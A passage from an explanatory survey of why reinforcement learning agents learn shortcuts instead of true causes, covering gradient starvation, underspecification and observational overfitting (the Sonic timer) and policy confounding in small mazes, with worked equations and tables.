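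For the coloured digits, the colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so no network could score more than 75%. In the portraits, the network had to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data.

The network trained with spectral decoupling still used the shortcut. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, the networks trained with and without the penalty both got 9.4% right, so both had learned to use colour. But the network with the penalty made less confident predictions from colour and had also learned the shapes, which outweighed the colour when both were present.

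There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. For the coloured digits, the researchers chose the settings with access to the test conditions, as they did for the rival methods. For the portraits, they used a variant with four settings to tune. In both training sets, the cue sometimes disagreed with the label, so the data contained evidence against relying on it.

### From labels to rewards

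An agent trains on rewards instead of labels, and the theory above assumes cross-entropy. A small example, which is only an illustration, suggests that the argument survives the change. Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing, and that it picks the right one with probability $p = \sigma(f)$. Its average reward is $p$, so the right action has an advantage of $1-p$ and the wrong one of $-p$. Averaging the policy gradient over both actions gives

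$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-p)\nabla f + (1-p)\,(-p)\,(-p)\nabla f = p(1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

| Probability of the right action | Factor for the policy, $p(1-p)$ | Factor for a classifier, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

When the agent almost always succeeds, the two factors are nearly equal, so it learns as little about a second cue as a confident classifier does. Unlike a classifier, it also learns slowly when it almost never succeeds.

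Suppose the agent always sees a wall and a coin together, the wall produces an input of 3 and the coin an input of 1, and $f$ is a weighted sum of the two inputs. Both weights start at zero and grow in proportion to their inputs, so the wall always contributes nine times as much to $f$ as the coin. When the agent picks the right action 99% of the time, $f$ is about 4.6, with 4.14 from the wall and 0.46 from the coin. If the agent then saw the coin alone, it would pick the right action only 61% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 32 million times as much training as the agent has had so far, because the factor $p(1-p)$ has become so small.

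Spectral decoupling would not help this agent. The coin and the wall always appear together, so every update is split between them in the same ratio, whatever the penalty. Real agents are also more complicated because they have many layers and their optimizers often rescale small gradients, although changing the optimizer did not help the crescent classifier.

The value function usually trains on squared error, which gives a similar outcome through a different calculation. The prediction moves towards the target in proportion to the difference between them and stops when they are equal. With the same two inputs and a coin worth 10, the wall ends up predicting 9 and the coin 1. Similarly, in the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that accompanies the light, because the food no longer surprises it. The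 same effect may be why the value function in CoinRun came to depend on the wall and not on the coin.

Reward-driven training doesn't always make features compete. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) analyses an agent that learns to chase a target using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The agent learns each independent direction in its inputs separately, at a speed proportional to that direction's variance, so learning one direction doesn't slow down another. A plausible reason is that the agent chooses its movement on a continuous scale, so no choice probability approaches 1 and shuts off the learning signal.

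Recent work on language models also uses the phrase "gradient starvation", but in other senses. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for a problem with a training method that compares each answer with the average of its group. If all four answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that group. In one run this happened to 69% of the groups. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the phrase for a problem in training on old data, where good answers have very little effect once the model has become unlikely to give them. Both papers are about whole answers losing their influence on training, not about competition between features.

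### Evidence from agents

The closest match to gradient starvation in trained agents comes from Brown and Young, who used PPO to train agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents trained with one goal object for 3 million steps, and 96 had a second stage of the same length with a new goal object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

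When the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap. For example, an agent that has learned to seek red crosses and then trains on red diamonds can already find its goal by colour, so it has little need to learn the shape. Agents also kept valuing first-stage features that were no longer part of the goal. Brown and Young likened the inhibited learning of the other feature to gradient starvation. In the simplified model they used to explain the agents' preferences, all features of a goal share the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, where $v$ is the value of the goal. This is the $p(1-p)$ from the illustration.

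The order of training had a limited effect, though. Brown and Young's model predicted the agents' preferences almost as well when it ignored the order of the stages. The experiments also used only one random seed per agent, one network design and one kind of maze.

Other research shows that reward-driven training can make an agent learn one thing at a time. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a task with two situations, each with its own right action, and a policy that uses one shared parameter for both. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in the two situations. Write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$, the same factor as in the illustration above. Under the policy gradient the two probabilities change as follows:

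$$\dot J_1 = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2,$$

and the same with the indices exchanged. The last term is interference through the shared parameter. If $J_1$ is 0.5 and $J_2$ is 0.1, then $J_1$ rises at a rate of 0.10 while $J_2$ falls at a rate of 0.006. The agent gets worse at the second situation until it has nearly mastered the first, and then it has to learn the second from a very low starting point, where $J_2(1-J_2)$ is close to zero.

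The result is a long plateau in the learning curve. In simulations that began with low performance, learning slowed to a rate of one in a hundred thousand or less in 20% of runs. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the same policy on labels, had it learn from random actions, or gave each situation its own network. With eight situations instead of two, the plateaus grew exponentially longer as training went on.

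Ray interference isn't quite the same as gradient starvation, because it involves competition between two situations that need different responses, whereas a coin and a wall in one picture call for the same response. Schaul and colleagues also stressed that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus, possibly because common engineering practices prevent them. Their analysis does show why the low end of the $p(1-p)$ curve matters. A behaviour that almost never earns reward produces almost no data to learn it from, so whatever earns reward early has an advantage.

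Learning one feature first may also do lasting damage to the network. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated its networks 100,000 times on them before normal training began. After almost a million further steps, the robot had still not recovered.

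In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained a robot with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. But a new agent that started with this robot's stored experience learned quickly. The data was good enough, and the first robot did poorly because of what the earlier training had done to its network. The researchers therefore reset some or all layers of their agents at intervals while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised one method's average score from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated robots, it raised the averages of two other methods from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762.

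Researchers disagree about why this happens. Nikishin and colleagues attributed it to overfitting to early data, but according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research has moved towards measurable causes inside the network, such as units that have stopped responding and parameters that have grown too large. If these are responsible, an agent may fail to learn a second cue even when there is plenty of error left to learn from. PPO agents like the ones in CoinRun are also less exposed to overfitting to early data, because they discard each batch of experience after a few updates. None of these experiments tested which features the agents used.

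Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) did the most relevant work on levels that an agent has never seen, in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 rounds. It started with too few pictures or with wrong labels, and they gradually corrected this over the first 1,000 rounds. The early faults hardly changed the final accuracy on the training pictures but clearly lowered accuracy on new pictures, even after 1,500 rounds on the complete and correct data. They proposed that networks keep using features learned early, which they called legacy features.

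They then turned to PPO agents, whose training data changes as the policy changes. At intervals they replaced the agent's network with a new one trained to copy the old one's outputs. Across six Procgen games with five runs each, this improved average performance on test levels. In Climber, it did so without improving performance on the training levels, so the new network had found a better way to produce the same behaviour. This supports the idea that a network's history matters. But copying would probably not stop a CoinRun agent from running right, because the new network learns from the old one's choices on levels where the coin is always at the end.

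### Order of learning or preferred solution

The first two explanations often predict the same shortcut, because the simple feature is usually also the one that a network learns first. Their predictions differ for a network that has learned the true cause first. If training is biased towards simple solutions, the network should gradually shift to the cue, but if learning one sufficient feature stops the network from learning others, it should keep relying on the cause.

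The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Scimeca and colleagues randomly disturbed their classifiers and retrained them, the classifiers drifted towards colour, while Brown and Young's agents kept much of what they had learned in the first stage. The two results may be compatible, since the disturbance presumably destroyed part of the head start that Brown and Young left intact.

Examples on which the shortcut fails are another test. Starvation only affects examples that the network already gets right. The ones it gets wrong keep their full gradient, so even a few exceptions should teach it about the true cause. But the networks of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues still depended on a simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time. Starvation alone doesn't explain that. (The networks may have memorised the exceptions, which would also have removed the error.)

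Noise in training may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats features as competing strategies and concludes that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the true cause. This is a theoretical result about classifiers, and small batches clearly don't guarantee that the true cause is learned. Brown and Young's agents still showed the inhibition when trained on batches of 64 steps, and varying the batch size did not solve the problem for Shah, Tamuly and colleagues.

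The two explanations also suggest different fixes. If simplicity bias is to blame, the fix is to change the network, or to change the pictures so that the true cause is easier to detect. Pezeshki and colleagues think learning the shortcut is harmless as long as the network also learns the other features, so they try to keep the network's errors from vanishing. This works best when the shortcut sometimes fails, but "go right" always works in the original CoinRun levels.

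## Third explanation: the training levels cannot tell the cue from the cause

The first two explanations concern the network and how it learns, while the third concerns the levels it learns from. If "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in every training level, the agent has no evidence in training for one rule over the other. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several solutions do equally well in training but behave differently outside it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a problem for machine learning as a whole. In reinforcement learning, the best-known theory covers a narrower case, in which the misleading features differ from level to level.

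### One task with many appearances

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, fix a single task, with the same situations, actions, rewards and rules of movement in every level. Only the picture changes:

$$o = h\left(f(s),\; g_\theta(s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, including the positions of the character and the monsters, and $\theta$ is the level number. The function $f$ produces the part of the picture that all levels share, $g_\theta$ produces the part that differs by level, such as the background and textures, and $h$ joins the two. An agent overfits observationally if it comes to depend on $g_\theta$. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ earns the same return in every level, so its generalization gap is zero.

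Both parts depend on the state, so the level-specific part can contain everything the agent needs, but in a form that is useful only in that level. If a cloud always hangs over the pit in level 12, the cloud is as good a signal to jump as the pit is. Earlier researchers had also put changing backgrounds into games, but Song and colleagues required the background to correlate with the agent's progress.

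### A linear example

Their simplest example is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of numbers that changes linearly, the cost is a sum of squares, and a linear policy can solve it. The example is a stand-in for a reinforcement learning agent. It has no images, and it involves no trial and error because the researchers could calculate the exact gradient of the cost.

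A one-step version with two inputs is enough to show the difficulty. The state is a number $s$, the agent adds an action $a$ to it, and the cost is $\frac{1}{2}(s+a)^2$, so the right action is $-s$. The shared input always equals $s$. The level-specific input equals $s$ in level A and $-s$ in level B. The policy multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. These three policies are all perfect in level A:

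| Weight on the shared input | Weight on the level-specific input | Cost in level A | Cost in level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | $0.5\,s^2$ |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | $2\,s^2$ |

Suppose the agent trains only on level A. The two inputs are always equal there, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If both start at zero, both end at −0.5. If they start at 0.2 and −0.4, they end at −0.2 and −0.8. Training stops when the cost reaches zero, and no error is left to move the weight on the level-specific input toward zero.

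In the general problem, $W_c$ is the matrix that turns the state into the shared inputs, $W_\theta$ is the matrix for the level-specific inputs, and $P$ is the best policy for someone who sees the state directly. With one training level, every mixture

$$K_\alpha = \begin{bmatrix}\alpha\,P W_c^\top & (1-\alpha)\,P W_\theta^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

has the lowest possible cost, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Over all levels only $\alpha = 1$ does, which means reading the shared part alone. Song and colleagues proved for the one-step problem that gradient descent on a single level cannot remove the level-specific component.

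More levels help, and for the one-step problem the proof includes an exact formula. Let the state have $n$ numbers, let there be $p$ level-specific inputs, and let the codes of the $m$ training levels not overlap. If all weights start at zero, the shared inputs end up with a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the weight they should have, and the average cost on new levels simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1+\frac{nm}{p}\right).$$

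Random starting weights increase the cost further, because training does not change weights in directions that no training level uses. The formula gives the results below for starting weights of variance 1, $n = 10$ and $p = 1000$. Song and colleagues also used these values of $n$ and $p$ as defaults. A policy that does nothing has a cost of 5.

| Training levels | Share of the correct weight on the shared inputs, zero start | Cost on new levels, zero start | Cost on new levels, random start |
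|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.26 | 76 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.045 | 50 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.001 | 1.0 |

From a random start, the policy is much worse than doing nothing even after it has learned ten levels perfectly. It becomes good only when the levels together use nearly all of the 1,000 irrelevant inputs. (Starting weights a tenth of the size would make the added cost a hundred times smaller, so this column depends heavily on how the network begins.)

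Song and colleagues measured the gap in the full multi-step problem instead of deriving it. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so four times as many dimensions meant about twice the gap. The one-step formula shows no such growth. They suggest, but did not prove, that the difference comes from the shape of the full problem's cost function, which lets gradient descent settle on worse solutions when there are more irrelevant dimensions.

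They also tested actual reinforcement learning agents. They used PPO on simulated control tasks with ten training levels, 30 shared inputs and 100 level-specific ones. Training improved the agents' performance on new levels in some tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, but not in others. The underlying task therefore affects how much an agent overfits, even if the irrelevant inputs follow the same recipe. (Network size also made a difference, which bears on whether larger networks help.)

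### The timer in Sonic

Song and colleagues designed these examples after finding a similar problem in a real game, Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving right, until it reached a reward of 5,000. They then made saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen to which the network's output is most sensitive. The maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

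The game is deterministic, so the same moves at the same moments always lead to the same place. The timer therefore correlates with the agent's progress through a level. The positions of background objects do too, because the objects slide backwards as the character moves forwards.

A saliency map does not prove that an agent relies on a feature, so the researchers carried out two further tests. They first trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, with no character, ground or enemies, and it still reached 5,000. Then they trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard and measured their reward on 11 unseen levels:

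| Network | Normal picture | Scoreboard blacked out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN, a small convolutional network | 1052 | 1141 | 8% |
| IMPALA, a deeper one | 1130 | 1250 | 11% |

The gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40, so they are probably real. They are small compared with the gap between 1,250 and 5,000, though those two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the test runs began from various positions in the levels. The timer explains only part of the agent's failure on new levels, and the background presumably explains some of the rest.

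Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in a more controlled test, in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They removed the randomness from the Atari game Pong, ended each game at the first point, and added a bar at the top of the screen that counted frames. They measured regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A PPO agent that saw only the bar had a regret of 0.023 in training. Its regret rose to 0.954 when the game began with a random number of idle moves that the bar did not count.

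An agent that saw the whole screen, including the bar, had a regret of 0.655 after the same change, although the ball and paddles were visible. When the researchers hid the bar during training, the regret was 0.001. Hiding the counter almost solved the problem in Pong but not in Sonic, probably because the Pong test changed only the starting moment, whereas a new Sonic level also has a new layout and scenery.

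### Cues in one level and cues in every level

Observational overfitting involves cues that are specific to a level, such as the cloud over the pit in level 12. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin is at the far right of every training level. In Song and colleagues' formula, the right-hand end of the level belongs to $f$, the shared part, which they assume to be useful. An agent that runs right has not overfitted by their definition, and its generalization gap can be zero.

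Suppose we replace the level-specific input in the two-input example with one that equals $s$ in every training level. Both weights again change by the same amount at every step, and both end at −0.5 if they start at zero. This time the number of training levels doesn't matter, because the two inputs are equal in all of them.

The CoinRun results fit this explanation. The generalization gap nearly disappeared as Cobbe and colleagues added levels, but Langosco and colleagues' agents still ran past the coin when it was moved. Adding levels of the same sort helps against a cue specific to one level, because each new level has a different one, but not against a cue that holds in every level. Only levels in which that cue fails can help there, and how many an agent needs is a separate question.

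The timer in Sonic is partly a general cue and partly a level-specific one. It runs the same way in every level, and "keep going while the clock runs" is probably a decent rule in all of them, but the timer reading at which the agent should jump differs from level to level.

The extreme case is training on a single appearance. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) used three then-current methods to train agents on six simulated robot tasks with the standard graphics. They then tested the agents on 100 versions with different floors, backgrounds, body colours, camera positions and lighting, but the same physics. The agents lost between 74% and 100% of their return. With the best of the three methods, a walking robot's return fell from 919 to 28. Changes of texture and scenery did the most damage, while the agents coped with small changes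 in camera position and lighting.

This failure differs somewhat from the one in Sonic. The standard background was always there, so it could not have indicated when reward was coming. But the agents also had no reason to learn to ignore it. This resembles the random-start column in the linear example, where weights that training never changed ruin the policy on new levels. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) changes one visual factor at a time, in 34 pairs of training and test settings, and some kinds of change still severely hurt a standard PPO agent's performance, while others matter much less.

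### Representations that keep too much or too little

Sonic's timer and the cloud over the pit may cause an agent to fail for different reasons. An agent that plays from images usually has convolutional layers, which turn the picture into a shorter list of numbers called the representation, and further layers that choose an action from those numbers. Hüyük and colleagues found a way to tell which part causes the failure. They retrain only the action layers of a trained agent in the test environment, and the improvement is the decision regret. Then they retrain the whole network, and any further improvement is the recognition regret.

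If the decision regret is larger, the representation contains what the agent needs, but also irrelevant details that the action layers wrongly rely on. Hüyük and colleagues call such a representation over-specific. If the recognition regret is larger, the representation is under-specific, meaning it has lost something the agent needs, often because it kept only a cue that was sufficient in training.

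They tested this with PPO agents in small mazes. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on the other side. The door was at the north end, in the middle or at the south end of a wall. In training, the colour of the key and door always matched the position: red for north, green for the middle and blue for south. In the test, they were always grey. The researchers altered what some of the agents saw:

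| What the agent saw | Regret in training | Regret in the test | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal picture | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Key and door always grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| False doors hiding the true one | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

The agent trained with false doors could find its way only by colour, so it had to learn the shortcut, and its representation was of little use once the colour disappeared. The agent trained with the normal picture could have learned either rule. Its representation still contained much of what it needed, but it treated mazes with the same door position but different colours as unrelated.

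The split is less clear than it looks from the averages. For the agent with the normal picture, the recognition part had a spread of 0.388 between runs, larger than its average. The test colour was also new to the agents, so it is hard to know whether the agent had learned "red means north" or was confused by a grey door. A test with a red door in the middle would have distinguished the two.

Hüyük and colleagues then tried to improve the agent that saw the normal picture by shrinking its representation to leave less room for irrelevant details. The decision regret fell as intended, but the recognition regret rose because the network now kept the colour cue and dropped the position of the door. The total regret did not improve.

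### A new level as hidden information

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that unseen levels cause a problem that affects agents more than classifiers. A player who knows a level knows things the screen doesn't show, such as what lies behind the next wall. An agent in a new level lacks this knowledge, so even a game with everything in view becomes one with hidden information. The paper calls this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means the gap is in the agent's knowledge.

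One of the paper's examples is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look into the enclosures one after another, or it can read a map. It has learned to read every map correctly in the zoos where it trained, so looking around there wastes time. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and looking around would be better, but training has taught it not to.

Another example is a task in which the agent guesses the category of a picture and may guess again if it is wrong. Suppose that for a new picture it should be 80% sure of one category and 20% sure of another, that it has no memory of earlier guesses, and that the game ends after 20 guesses. If it always gives the likelier answer, it makes 4 wrong guesses on average, because one time in five it repeats the same mistake 20 times. If it instead gives the likelier answer two thirds of the time and the other answer one third of the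 time, it makes about 0.8. On the training pictures, the agent knows the answer, so it makes no wrong guesses if it always gives that answer and 0.5 on average if it gives it only two thirds of the time. Training therefore teaches the agent to always give the likelier answer, which is the worse policy for new pictures.

The paper's remedy is to train several policies on different subsets of the levels and penalise them for disagreeing. The paper reports that this did better on new levels than standard methods in Procgen games with as few as 50 training levels.

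In CoinRun, the hidden information would be what the reward is for. An unsure agent could make a short detour to touch the coin and then continue to the end of the level. In the original levels, this policy earns the same reward as running right, because the coin is at the end. So training neither penalizes nor teaches caution here, whereas in the guessing task it penalizes caution. Training policies on different subsets of levels would probably not help, since the coin is at the end in all of them and nothing would lead the policies to behave differently.

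### What this explanation leaves open

The training levels allow both rules, but they do not determine which one the agent will learn. In the two-input example, the outcome depends on the starting weights and on the strength of the inputs, which is an aspect of availability. Likewise, the maze levels did not determine that a smaller representation would keep the door's colour and lose its position.

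The same levels can even produce different outcomes within one agent, as with the policy and the value function in CoinRun, so something other than the levels must explain the difference.

Brown and Young suggest that how easy a feature is to learn might matter less if agents trained for much longer. They cite research on networks that improved on new data long after they had fitted their training data. In the linear example, extra training changes nothing once the loss is zero. A deep network may behave differently, but Brown and Young did not test this.

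A network can also learn a shortcut from data that isn't ambiguous. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained classifiers on data that favoured the complex features, and the classifiers still relied on the simple one.

If the levels are ambiguous, the designer has to supply the missing information. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the right action rarely changes when objects shift slightly. During training, they randomly swap neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer so that the network can't depend on exact locations. They report that this works better than similar methods on new Procgen levels. A classifier trained on one collection of handwritten digits recognised 91.2% of the digits in another with this method and 81.6% without it. But the method probably wouldn't make a CoinRun agent go for the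 coin, because swapping neighbouring positions still leaves the coin at the right-hand end of the level.

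## Fourth explanation: the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation

In CoinRun, the level generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so the agent never sees an exception in training, however it plays. In other environments exceptions exist, but the agent stops meeting them once it settles on a route. It then sees only the situations along that route, where a cue may go with reward even if it wouldn't elsewhere. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. They demonstrated it in trained reinforcement learning agents, though only in very small mazes and with short lists of numbers as input instead of pictures.

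### A maze where location makes memory unnecessary

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent starts on the left and a green goal and a purple goal are on the right. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal matching the goal it should reach, and the signal then disappears. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. It observes its location at every step, and its network also receives a series of past observations, so the signal remains available to it.

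If the agent moves at random, predicting its reward requires both the signal and its location. But the penalty for each step favours short routes. Suppose the agent learns to go up first when the signal is green and down first when it is purple, and then to head right. After the first step, its location reveals the signal, because it is on the upper route only when the signal was green. It can then ignore the signal, the true cause, and choose its actions from its location, a correlated cue, without losing any reward.

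The correlation depends on the agent's habit of keeping the green and purple routes apart. The layout of the maze doesn't force the agent to do this, because there are other routes of the same length. If the two routes shared some cells, the agent's location in those cells would not reveal the signal.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. The agent could have made the same change of route in the original maze by moving up or down twice. An agent that remembers the signal can still find the correct goal after slipping, but one that relies on its location goes to the wrong goal.

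Suau and colleagues use the term "out-of-trajectory generalization" for the ability to cope with this. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, and it comes back with a photocopy. It could have taken this route at any time during training. A wet floor or an order for a glass of water would test something different, because neither was part of the training environment.

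### The definition

Suau and colleagues start from the full state $s$, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A representation $\Phi$ keeps some of these variables. It is sufficient in general if the variables it keeps predict the reward and their own next values as well as the full state would, in every state and for every action. In the T-maze, the signal and the current location are together sufficient in general, and neither can be left out.

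A weaker requirement is that the representation works in the states that a particular policy $\pi$ visits and for the actions it takes there. Under the policy with two separate routes, location alone meets this requirement from the first step on. If an agent never moves, even a representation with no variables meets it.

To express the difference, the definition uses the do-operator from causal inference. Normally, one observes that a variable has some value and takes into account how it usually comes to have that value. Writing $\operatorname{do}$ around the variable means setting it to that value from outside, so that the usual history no longer counts. A policy $\pi$ confounds a representation $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

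$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\operatorname{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or

$$P^\pi(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a) \neq P^\pi(\Phi(s')\mid\operatorname{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

where $R^\pi$ is the reward, $P^\pi$ a probability under the policy and $s'$ the next state. The left-hand sides cover only the states that the policy visits. The right-hand sides cover every possible state in which the kept variables have the same values, whether or not the agent ever gets there.

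If the representation is "at the green goal", the reward there is always +1 under the habitual policy, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If someone placed the agent at the green goal, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The policy confounds the representation because the reward expected when the agent goes there itself differs from the reward expected when it is placed there.

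Suau and colleagues prove that a policy can make a generally necessary variable unnecessary only through confounding. Without confounding, the smaller set of variables that omits the variable would predict rewards correctly in all states, including those the agent never visits. The variable would then not be necessary in general, which contradicts the assumption.

A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In another example, an agent that can see a clock crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding cells with a penalty. If it always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can work out its position from the clock and choose every action from the time alone. The clock would be useless to an agent that moved at random. This is a thought experiment inspired by the Sonic timer, and Suau and colleagues did not train agents on it.

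The theorem shows that the agent can drop the true cause, but not that it will. In an earlier version of the paper, Suau and colleagues wrote that an agent may drop a variable if keeping it takes extra effort, which brings back the first explanation. But forgetting alone may be enough to make the agent drop the cause, because when nearly all the training data comes from one route, little of it maintains what the network learned about other routes.

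### Key2Door and Diversion

The other two mazes test whether the same thing happens with other kinds of information.

In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the beginning of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. It sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has the key. In training it always starts at the left, and if it follows the best route, it has the key by the third cell. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key.

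In Diversion, the agent sees everything that matters for the task. Seven of its eight inputs give its column and the eighth gives its row. The shortest path to the goal stays in the top row, so once the agent has learned that path, the eighth input never changes. In the test, a sign blocks the top row and the agent has to use the bottom one.

| Maze | What the agent needs in general | What is enough on its usual route | Change in the test |
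|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Signal and location | Location | Ice moves the agent to the other route |
| Key2Door | Location and whether it has the key | Location | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Column and row | Column | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

### What happened during training

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and DQN, ten runs each, and regularly paused training to test them on both the original and altered mazes. With PPO, scores on both versions rose at first. Then, as the agent committed to one route, its score on the altered version fell while its score on the original stayed high. This happened in all three mazes.

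The agents' early success in the altered mazes matters as much as their later failure, because it shows that they lost the ability to handle them through further training. If they had failed throughout, they might never have learned what to do there.

Tests of the PPO agent's network in the T-maze confirmed this. The network received the same series of observations twice, once with the signal switched from green to purple, and the tests measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the signal made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference in the top right corner, where the agent has to choose a goal. Its influence there was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. Meanwhile, the signal had become more and more important at the starting cell, where the agent used it to choose a route before ignoring it for the rest of the maze.

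The network learned the true cause first, then switched to the simpler rule. Simplicity bias predicts this switch and gradient starvation doesn't, so this case helps distinguish the first two explanations. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the agent's data changed during training, and the theory of gradient starvation assumes fixed data.

DQN did well on the altered mazes long after it had found the best route. Its scores there were slightly lower, but only because the altered mazes take more steps and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from what its current policy has just experienced. DQN is off-policy and trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that drops its oldest entries when full. The buffer therefore still contains experience from earlier policies, in which location and signal were not yet correlated.

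This protection depends on the size of the buffer. With room for 100,000 experiences, DQN kept its score on the altered T-maze, but with room for 10,000 its score declined. Buffer size also affected the results in the other two mazes. The T-maze score may have declined because the small buffer discarded the random experience from early in training. DQN began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps, a fifth of the training. The small buffer had therefore lost its last random experience by step 30,000, whereas the large one could hold the entire training history. An agent that trains for 200 million steps on images, as the CoinRun agents did, could hardly store all its experience, so the result for the large buffer may not carry over to such agents.

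Random actions also keep the data varied. When Suau and colleagues made the environment replace 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, the agent's score on the altered T-maze no longer declined. DQN with the small buffer also maintained its score in this maze if it continued to choose 10% of its actions at random. Both changes helped in Diversion, but neither solved the problem in Key2Door.

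Figures from a later paper point to a likely reason. They are for a slightly different Key2Door, in which the agent can only move left or right. When 20% of its moves are random, half of those are still correct by chance, so the agent makes the best move about 90% of the time. With that much noise, an agent next to the door has the key 99.9% of the time. To arrive without it, the agent would have to miss the key near the start and then travel the whole corridor, whereas in the T-maze a couple of random moves are presumably enough to put it on the wrong route. The amount of noise an agent needs therefore depends on how many unlikely moves it takes to end up on a different route from its usual one. Too much noise, however, changes which route is best.

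### How the advantage counters the effect

Suau, the first author of *Bad Habits*, argues in the later paper *Breaking Habits* (2025) that weighting by the advantage, a standard part of policy gradient methods, already works against policy confounding. These methods usually weight each recorded step by its advantage, but they can also use the plain value $Q(s,a)$. Both choices give the same gradient on average over unlimited data. The usual reason for preferring the advantage is that it makes the estimate less noisy.

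Suppose the agent's representation $\Phi$ contains only its location. The value function can then give only one number per location, an average over all the situations that the agent encounters there. Let $P$ be the share of one particular combination of state and action among everything the agent experiences at this location, and let $\tilde Q$ be the average value of all the other combinations. The value of the location is $PQ + (1-P)\tilde Q$. Subtracting this from $Q$ gives the advantage:

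$$A = (1-P)\,(Q-\tilde Q)$$

The more often a combination occurs, the smaller its weight. If the representation contains all the true causes, $P$ is just the probability of the action, and the formula gives the same advantage, $1-p$, as the two-action example in the section on gradient starvation.

Suau illustrates this with his version of Key2Door. The corridor has seven locations, numbered 0 to 6, with the key at the left and the door beyond location 6. The agent starts at location 2 and has to go left for the key before heading for the door. Opening the door with the key gives a reward of 1, arriving without it gives 0, and each step subtracts 0.01. Unlike in the earlier version, the agent observes whether it has the key, so it doesn't need memory. Even so, it may learn to ignore that input and move right whenever it is at location 6.

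The correlation is there from the beginning. Under a completely random policy, the agent already has the key 83% of the time when it is at location 6, and the figure rises as the policy improves:

| Probability of the best move | Agent at location 6 has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
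| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
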